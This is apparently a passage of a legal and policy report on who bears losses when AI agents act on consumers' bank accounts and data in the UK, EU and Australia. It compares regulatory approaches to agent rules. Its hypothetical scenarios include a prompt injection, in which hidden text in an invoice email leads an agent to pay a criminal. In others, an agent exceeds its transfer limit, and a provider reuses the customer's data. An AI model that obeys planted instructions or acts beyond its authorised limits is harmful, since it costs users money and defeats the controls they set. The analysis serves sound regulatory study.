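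The 2024 Act extended the protection to firms that handle instructions for actions, but it is much less clear how the extended protection fits with other law. Suppose a minister had declared account closure a type of CDR action, and Maya's agent instructed her bank to close a savings account a week before it paid a A$90 bonus. The bank followed a valid instruction, so it would probably rely on section 56GC. But the CDR Rules cover only the instruction, and ordinary banking law governs the closure. If that law or the bank's terms required a warning about the bonus, a court would have to decide whether the protection excused the bank from giving it.

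Richards's doubt about where an instruction ends also affects who is liable for mistakes. A broad reading of section 56GC would let a bank escape duties that Parliament imposed for other reasons, while a narrow reading would leave banks exposed to liability for following instructions they aren't allowed to refuse. No court will have to choose between these readings until an action is available.

### Who answers for misused data

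Australia makes the accredited firm responsible for its partners. If an unaccredited start-up runs Maya's agent as a CDR representative, the Rules treat anything it does with her data as the act of its accredited principal, even if the start-up broke their contract. The same applies to an outsourced service provider. Maya can complain about the accredited firm, and the Act lets anyone who suffers loss from a breach of the privacy safeguards sue for damages.

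Under the GDPR and its UK version, a controller is liable for damage caused by processing that breaks the law. A processor is liable only if it breaches a duty that the law places on processors or departs from the controller's lawful instructions. Either avoids liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for what happened. If several firms are responsible for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and that firm can then claim the others' shares.

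A provider can't simply blame its software. In the *juris* case (2024), a German company argued that an employee had ignored its instructions about a customer's objection to marketing. The EU's Court of Justice held that a controller can't avoid liability just by showing that someone under its authority failed to follow instructions. The excuse should be weaker still for a company whose AI model didn't follow a prompt, since an employee at least has a will of their own.

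Maya is worse off under the UK and EU approach than under Australia's when a connecting firm passes her data to a general assistant. The assistant's company normally decides how to use the data, so it is a separate controller. If that company misuses her transaction data, the connecting firm can say that it only did what she asked. She must claim against the assistant's company, which may be abroad and may have no financial licence. In Australia she could hold the accredited principal responsible.

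A claimant also has to show harm. In the *Österreichische Post* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation, but that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Distress can be enough, though courts tend to award modest sums for it, and few people will sue for those on their own.

### Does the EU's new product liability law help?

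The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for damage from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Its definition of a product now expressly includes software, and its recitals mention AI systems and software used over the internet. The directive therefore covers agent software that a company supplies commercially.

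That coverage will rarely help Maya's counterpart in Munich, because the Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes. According to the recitals, pure economic loss and privacy infringements don't trigger liability by themselves. She may have a claim if an agent wipes her family photos while tidying her files, but she would need another legal basis if it sends €2,000 to a thief or leaks her bank statements.

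The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove negligence by companies that make or use AI, but abandoned it in 2025. The UK hasn't adopted the EU's new product rules. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't clearly cover software supplied online and excludes purely financial losses.

### The agent misreads Maya's goal

The June transfers that left Maya £150 short of her rent were all within her limits, so she authorised them. Her UK bank did nothing wrong and owes her nothing. If the failed rent payment costs her £25 in charges, she can ask the agent's provider to pay, arguing that it didn't use reasonable care.

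The strength of her claim depends on what the provider could have known. If her bank already had a standing order for the new rent of £1,050, a careful provider would have asked for access to it before moving "spare" money. If the increase appeared only in a letter to her, the provider has a good defence. She wouldn't go to court over £25, but if the provider is licensed she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable rather than only applying strict legal rights.

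In Munich the user would probably have approved each transfer on her phone. The provider could argue that she had three chances to refuse. She might reply that she approved the transfers because the provider's agent told her the money was spare. An Australian whose agent used PayTo couldn't rely on the ePayments Code, because she had agreed to the transfers. She would have to show that the provider hadn't used due care and skill.

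Ashfords notes that agents would be hard to trust if users bore the risk of every permitted payment, and could be too expensive to offer if providers were liable for every unexpected outcome. A standard of care falls between the two, but each case then has to be argued on its facts.

### The agent exceeds its limits and the bank pays

On Monday 29 June, Maya has £1,400 in her current account. The agent tells her bank to move £2,000 to her savings, ten times her limit for one transfer. The bank's check fails, the payment goes through and she is £600 overdrawn.

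She didn't consent to a £2,000 transfer, so the whole payment is unauthorised, not just the £1,800 above the limit. If she tells her bank on Tuesday, it must refund her by the end of Wednesday 1 July, the day her rent is due. It must also date the refund no later than the original payment, so she owes no overdraft interest. She can't keep both the refund and the £2,000 that reached her savings, so the bank will want that money back. If the agent had sent it to a stranger, the bank would have to pursue the stranger or the payment firm for the money.

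The payment firm shouldn't have sent the order and the bank shouldn't have accepted it. The regulations make the payment firm compensate the bank unless it can show that its service worked properly, but they give no formula for splitting a loss that both could have prevented. The firms have to resolve that between themselves, without involving Maya. The same rules apply in the EU. In Australia, a bank that has signed up to the ePayments Code should refund her if the Code requires consent to the particular transaction.

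### A planted instruction misleads the agent

Maya's sweeping permission would stop a payment to a criminal, so suppose she has also let the agent pay household bills of up to £300 to anyone she owes. A plumber emails an invoice for £180. A criminal who has broken into the plumber's email account has added hidden text with different bank details, and the agent pays the criminal.

Her bank will argue that she authorised bills of this size and left the choice of payee to the agent, while she will argue that she authorised payments only to people she owes, and she has never owed this person anything. She would clearly win if she had approved the plumber's bank details in advance, but because the choice of payee was open, the outcome is uncertain. The scam reimbursement rules might cover her if "a consumer" includes a consumer's agent, but she would get back only £80 after the maximum excess.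 Her claim against the provider is stronger than her claim over the rent, because planted instructions are a well-known danger and a careful provider would check a change of bank details before paying.

She also still owes the plumber £180, unless the plumber's own carelessness let the criminal in. A refund from the bank would not cancel that debt.

The position is similar under the EU's current rules, except that she would usually have approved the payment herself and seen the payee's details. The PSR might treat the payment as one that a fraudster changed. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in 2025, requires banks and some other firms to prevent and respond to scams, but does not entitle victims to an automatic refund. Unless a bank had failed in those duties, an Australian would probably bear the loss or have to recover it from the provider.

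### The provider reuses her data

After the overdraft in June, the provider uses Maya's transactions to target her with adverts for expensive loans. She never asked for this. Her bank isn't responsible, because it gave the data to a licensed firm at her request, and in Australia section 56GC protects the bank.

In the UK the provider has broken the rule that an account information firm may use the data only for the service the customer requested, and has very likely broken data protection law too. She can complain to the ombudsman, the data protection regulator or both, and can claim compensation for distress. In the EU she has similar rights under PSD2 and the GDPR. In Australia direct marketing needs its own consent, and an accredited principal would be liable if its representative did this.

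If the agent made the decision itself, for example because it was told to "find offers that suit each customer", the provider would still be responsible for giving it that goal and the data. But the customer may never find out, because misuse of her data wouldn't appear on her statement as a wrong payment would.

The table shows who would probably bear the loss in each case under the law now in force.

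| What goes wrong | Australia | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads her goal, within its limits | Maya, unless the provider lacked due care and skill | Maya, unless the provider lacked reasonable care | Maya, unless the provider's service was defective. Unsettled: how much her own approval of each transfer counts against her |
| Agent exceeds its limits and the bank pays | Bank, if it has signed up to the ePayments Code. Unsettled: whether letting an agent use the account counts as consent | Bank, which can recover from the payment firm. Unsettled: the split if both were at fault | Bank, which can recover from the payment firm. Unsettled: the split if both were at fault |
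| Planted instruction misleads the agent | Probably Maya, unless the provider or a bank failed in its duties. Unsettled: how scam rules treat software | Unsettled: whether the payment was authorised, and whether scam refunds cover a deceived agent | Usually Maya, if she approved the payment. Unsettled: whether the PSR will treat it as unauthorised |
| Provider reuses her data | Provider, or the accredited firm that is its principal | Provider, if she can show harm | Provider, if she can show harm |

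Most of these disputes would depend on records that Maya doesn't have. The bank and the payment firm bear the burden of proof for an unauthorised payment, but if the agent misread her goal, Maya has to prove her case, and the provider holds the log. Ashfords recommends that providers keep the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs and the reason it did or didn't ask for confirmation. Under the GDPR, Maya can demand a copy of the personal data in such a log, but only if the provider has kept the log.

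## Who should set the rules for agents that use consumer data rights?

Clearer rules could settle many disputes over an agent's mistakes. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a bank must accept a mandate Maya has signed, and whether tricking her agent counts as tricking her. People disagree about who should decide. Sheldon Mills wants the UK's financial regulator to lead, through open finance. Payment companies and North American data-sharing firms are already working on their own standards. In Australia, Scott Farrell would keep the CDR built around people and add a layer for agents. Some European banks would prefer to give outsiders less access to customers' data.

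### Putting agent rules into open finance

Mills recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for AI agents in financial services. The framework would set expectations on mandates, identity, control and liability, and build on existing regulation instead of creating a new regime. He argues that an agent needs access to data, an identity that firms trust and a way to carry out actions. These currently come from separate systems, and he thinks agents can't safely do more than assist people until the systems work together. Part of the solution, digital identity for individuals, is outside the FCA's remit.

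He gives the FCA four options:

- write a trusted agent protocol that firms must follow when they build agents
- develop agent standards within open finance, perhaps through an industry committee with input from regulators
- agree principles with international standard-setters
- work with other regulators on a protocol for the whole economy, linked to the government's smart data schemes

Mills recommends the open finance option because the FCA already has a plan for open finance, and because agents will soon do more than make payments. He expects standards developed this way to spread across financial markets. He concedes that the main drawback is that people may be using agents for savings, investments, insurance and lending before common standards exist. The FCA could write a separate protocol first, or alongside the open finance work. He thinks a protocol for the whole economy could bring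 vast benefits but might exceed the FCA's powers or capacity.

The FCA's *Open finance* (2026), a roadmap published in April, shows how long the delay could be. The FCA promised a discussion paper on the first open finance scheme in the last quarter of 2026. It planned to seek views on a long-term framework in 2027 and work with industry to launch schemes between 2028 and 2030. The discussion paper does not appear to have been published by 5 December. The FCA's early priorities are mortgages and small business lending, so a scheme covering Maya's savings may come later. By comparison, Mills counted more than 20 new frontier AI models between starting his review in late 2025 and publishing it in July 2026.

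A hypothetical example in the roadmap still supports Mills's choice. Sara's bank uses data from several firms to overpay her mortgage each month. The software keeps checking that she can afford the overpayments and stays within limits she has set, and the bank suggests a pause when her spending rises. The FCA calls this a dashboard, but Sara's arrangement with it is much like Maya's with her agent. Open finance standards that covered only data would not cover the part of the service that moves Sara's money.

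### How the FCA has responded

In July the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said Mills's recommendations built on work the regulator was already doing, but didn't commit to any of them. The FCA went further in October, when its chief data officer, Rusu, gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the FCA plans a framework that covers agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. This is close to what Mills recommended.

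In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what the regulator expects of firms and technology companies. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, Albu reported. At the end of November it gave firms examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

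The FCA therefore seems to have accepted the substance of the recommendation, but it isn't clear which of the four options it will choose. In April, before the review came out, Rusu's *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (2026) described open finance as the foundation of a more intelligent financial system, which points towards the option Mills prefers. But rules on identifying agents and checking their authority don't depend on open finance, so the FCA could write them sooner.

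Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in June that "Legislation will never keep up", according to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026). This is a good reason to put detail in the regulator's rules and guidance, which it can change faster than Parliament can change a statute. But legislation still governs some of the hardest questions, since Parliament sets the boundary of what the FCA regulates and the refund rules for unauthorised payments are in regulations.

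The regulator-led approach is strongest on accountability. The FCA can refuse or withdraw a licence, and it told technology companies in November that calling themselves technology providers doesn't remove the need for one. The approach is weaker on coverage for now. Albu reports that the FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an AI agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. Licensed payment firms keep their right of access, but a bank has little reason to accept an agent that connects any other way.

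A standard that every bank had to accept would help small agent companies most, because they are least able to negotiate with each bank separately.

### Letting industry go first

The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on the UK government's website, recommends that industry lead. It proposes a "trust framework" for payments by agents, made up of legal rules on liability and disputes, a standard way to identify agents, and technical standards for authentication. Industry would develop the standards first, perhaps convened by a neutral body, the Centre for Finance, Innovation and Technology. Government and regulators would support the work and change the law where necessary.

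The plan starts with agent payments because they are close to wide use and raise problems that other agent services will share, such as several companies and agents handling one transaction. Mills wants to move beyond payments because other services will share these problems. If the payment rules arrive years before open finance does, agents will be able to spend people's money before they can reliably see those people's savings, debts and insurance. Maya's agent left her short of rent in much this way.

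In North America, the Financial Data Exchange (FDX) has begun to work out how agents affect data sharing. FDX is an industry body that sets technical standards, and its members include banks, app developers and the companies that connect them. Its *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (April 2026) describes three roles for an agent: fetching data with a firm's own credentials, managing a customer's permissions on her behalf, and logging in with her password.

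An agent that manages permissions is the newest of these and the hardest to fit into existing rules. In FDX's example, a customer connects her bank account to a budgeting app and asks an AI assistant to manage the connection. Over the next several years, the assistant renews access each time it expires. When the app also asks for access to her investment accounts, the assistant may accept or refuse without asking her. Consent screens are designed for a person to read, but no person reads them in this case.

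FDX also discusses what it calls the third-hop problem, in which a budgeting company's agent fetches transactions from a bank and sends them to an outside AI company that has no agreement with the bank. In a better design, the agent asks the AI model only for the information it needs, such as the category for a merchant code, without sending the customer's transactions. Engineers are better placed than a legislature to write this kind of detail into a standard.

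The brief contains more questions than answers, and FDX invited responses until 29 May. It excluded liability for an agent's mistakes and minimum quality standards for agents, both of which matter a great deal to consumers. FDX's members could settle some of this in contracts, but a customer who is not a party to those contracts would still depend on the law.

### Whether industry standards would join up

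As of March 2026, FDX listed nine protocols for agents. Seven cover purchases, payments or dealings between agents, and they come from different sponsors, including Google, Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe. FDX found no outside body setting technical standards for agents that use financial data with a customer's permission. Mills makes a similar complaint about the UK, saying that fragmented data access, identity checks and payment systems are holding agents back.

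Visa and Mastercard could decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing more quickly than a looser group like FDX, because their rules bind banks and shops. But those rules cover only card payments, and the networks have no reason to make it easier for agents to pay from a bank account instead.

A voluntary standard also lets each bank offer the minimum, as the large US banks did when they gave outside agents read-only access. The UK's FCA says the barriers to open finance include weak incentives for firms to take part and unequal access to data.

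The record of industry-led data sharing is mixed. FDX credits industry collaboration with moving most data-sharing connections in North America from older methods to token-based interfaces that use its standards. In the UK, the competition authority mandated sweeping, while the commercial scheme for other variable recurring payments started only in 2026, after the FCA had helped industry set up a company with 31 participating firms to run it. The difference is partly because sweeping is simpler and less risky than paying strangers, but banks' weak incentives also contributed.

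The work could be divided between industry and a body with legal power. Industry can write the message formats, probably faster than the FCA, but the other body has to require banks to accept them and decide who bears the losses. Pinsent Masons reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks the biggest issues are likely to include how users consent to many transactions and who is liable for errors. She sees them as matters for both regulation and industry standards.

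### Farrell's extra layer

The overlay that Farrell called for in May could take many forms, but it would leave the CDR itself designed for humans.

In one version, an Australian customer would consent and authorise as she does today, and keep the same two dashboards. A separate set of rules for accredited firms would govern what happens between her and her agent. The firm might have to record which agent is acting, what she asked for and which decisions the agent must refer back to her. This should be quicker than rebuilding the scheme because her bank wouldn't have to change anything. Farrell chairs the body that writes the technical standards, but the government would have to make any changes to the CDR Rules.

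The drawback is that the bank couldn't see the new layer, so it couldn't refuse a request that broke the instructions of the customer, who would rely on the accredited firm to enforce them. The firm would still be clearly accountable, because it is already responsible for what its representatives and suppliers do with the customer's data.

Australia's twelve-month limit on an individual's consent protects people only if a person, not an agent, has to renew it, so FDX's example of the assistant that keeps renewing access is a good test of the idea. An overlay that followed Farrell's principle would let an agent use a consent but not give, extend or widen one. That would rule out The Paypers' proposal for a single standing consent across many services, at least for services the customer hadn't approved.

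This strictness has a drawback. In another of FDX's examples, a customer lets an assistant read her current account for budgeting, then asks whether she is paying too much for insurance, which requires data her permission doesn't cover. FDX warns that if the official route can't handle such changes, agents may go back to using passwords. The risk is real in Australia, which hasn't banned screen scraping. But one extra request when the customer asks for something new is a small burden, because she is there to answer it.

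The CDR has the advantage of already covering banking and energy under one set of rules. For now, though, the new layer would be added to a read-only scheme that few Australians use.

### The fear of the largest technology firms

Germany's cooperative banks raised this fear about FIDA. In general terms, they argue that the companies best able to use a data right are those that already own the assistants on people's phones, even though the right appears to help small competitors.

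Mills explains how such a company could gain power without owning a bank. If people ask an assistant to find and buy financial products, the assistant's owner can influence which products they see, how those products are ranked and who profits. The owner might be a phone operating system maker, a chatbot company or a comparison site. Insurance News reported the same concern from his review in *AI agents to be ‘powerful gatekeepers’*. Mills treats it as a reason to watch competition closely, and does not conclude that consumers should have less access to their data.

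There is some evidence for the concern. According to the Mills Review, around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes uneven competition, in which regulated firms have strict duties and unregulated AI providers can grow quickly without them. According to the plan, UK banks also have no practical alternative to a small number of global AI and cloud companies. This dependence weakens the case for restricting data, because a bank that kept its customers' data away from those companies' assistants might still use their models to run its own assistant.

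The FCA takes the opposite view, that data sharing reduces the advantage of firms that already hold the data and lets new ones in. UK open banking has about 145 active third parties, so many firms can enter, but the figure doesn't measure how users are divided among them. The market also developed before general assistants could connect to bank accounts.

Nolan replies that large platforms can negotiate access whether or not the law grants it. The connections OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged in the United States fit that view. Neither had launched them in Europe by late November, so there is no European evidence yet on whether a data right would mainly help such companies or their smaller rivals.

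Banks also have their own reasons to be wary. Mills estimates that low-interest accounts in the UK hold £300 billion. If agents moved all of it to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would gain £3 billion a year, mostly at the banks' expense. The real gain would probably be smaller because banks would respond. Some might cut their best rates, which currently go to the few customers who shop around. Mills thinks that if enough people delegated to agents, money could move continuously and change how firms price savings and insurance.

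Restricting data is a blunt way to deal with a biased assistant. The EU Data Act's ban on gatekeepers protects smaller rivals but also overrides customers who would choose a large platform. A duty to rank products honestly would address bias more directly. Australia's 2024 Act goes some way towards this by requiring firms to be fair when they suggest an action. But a ranking duty would be hard to enforce, since a customer can't easily tell why an assistant left out a product.

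Mills also proposes a free, public-interest AI service for financial information and guidance. He worries that the best AI tools will be available only to people who can pay, or will serve commercial interests. People could use the service to check a commercial assistant's advice, but as he describes it, it would not move their money.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts, and a few years of experience could change people's minds about them. They include whether industry standards will converge or leave banks supporting several at once, whether strict consent rules push people towards sharing passwords, and whether data rights favour large firms or small ones.

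Farrell's position differs because it doesn't rest only on predictions. Even if an agent were shown to renew and cancel permissions more sensibly than most people do, someone could still think that people have the right to decide whether to share their own bank data, much as competent adults make their own medical decisions when a doctor would choose better. Others would say that people exercise that right when they choose the agent.

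The objection to technology companies from outside Europe is also partly about values. Many opponents would not want European finance to depend on an American assistant even if it got customers better deals. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* expresses some of this concern but rejects protectionism. It proposes supporting domestic alternatives and supervising critical AI providers.

Waiting for a complete framework leaves people uploading statements and sharing passwords, but moving early means that some will trust agents under rules that turn out to be inadequate. Nobody has measured these harms well enough to compare them. Even with good figures, people would disagree about whether a regulator should worry more about harm it allowed or harm it failed to prevent.

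### Maya's agent in another sector and another country

Suppose Maya also wants her agent to manage her electricity contract, and she has kept a bank account in Munich from a year working there. The table shows what she could expect if each approach achieved its aims.

| Approach | Savings at several UK banks | Electricity contract | Account in Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rules within UK open finance | One set of standards, once a scheme covers savings | A separate smart data scheme, perhaps with different rules | EU rules, through a firm with an EU licence |
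| Industry standards | Works with banks that adopt the same standard | Works if the supplier adopts it | Could work the same way, but EU law still applies |
| A scheme like Australia's with a layer for agents | One scheme for all participating banks | The same scheme | Outside the scheme |
| Access only under contract | Each bank's own assistant, or one it has a deal with | The supplier's own assistant, or one it has a deal with | The bank's own assistant, or one it has a deal with |

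Of the four options in the Mills Review, only the economy-wide protocol would directly cover Maya's electricity. The FCA does plan to connect open finance with other sectors, and is exploring with the energy sector whether bank data could show who would benefit from social tariffs, which are cheaper rates for people who struggle with bills. But that single use of data wouldn't let Maya give one instruction covering both her bank and her energy supplier.

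International work is at an even earlier stage. The FCA is taking part in Project Aperta, which is testing how to share financial data across borders. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, runs the project from Hong Kong. Its first uses are opening bank accounts for small businesses and financing trade, so it won't help Maya soon.

Industry protocols would cross borders most easily, since a card network or an AI company can use the same technical standard in London and Munich. But if a customer had an account in each city, her legal protection would still depend on where each account was. If her agent made an unauthorised payment from each account, she would have to claim from two banks under two sets of refund rules. A common protocol could help her mainly by giving both banks the same record of what she had allowed.
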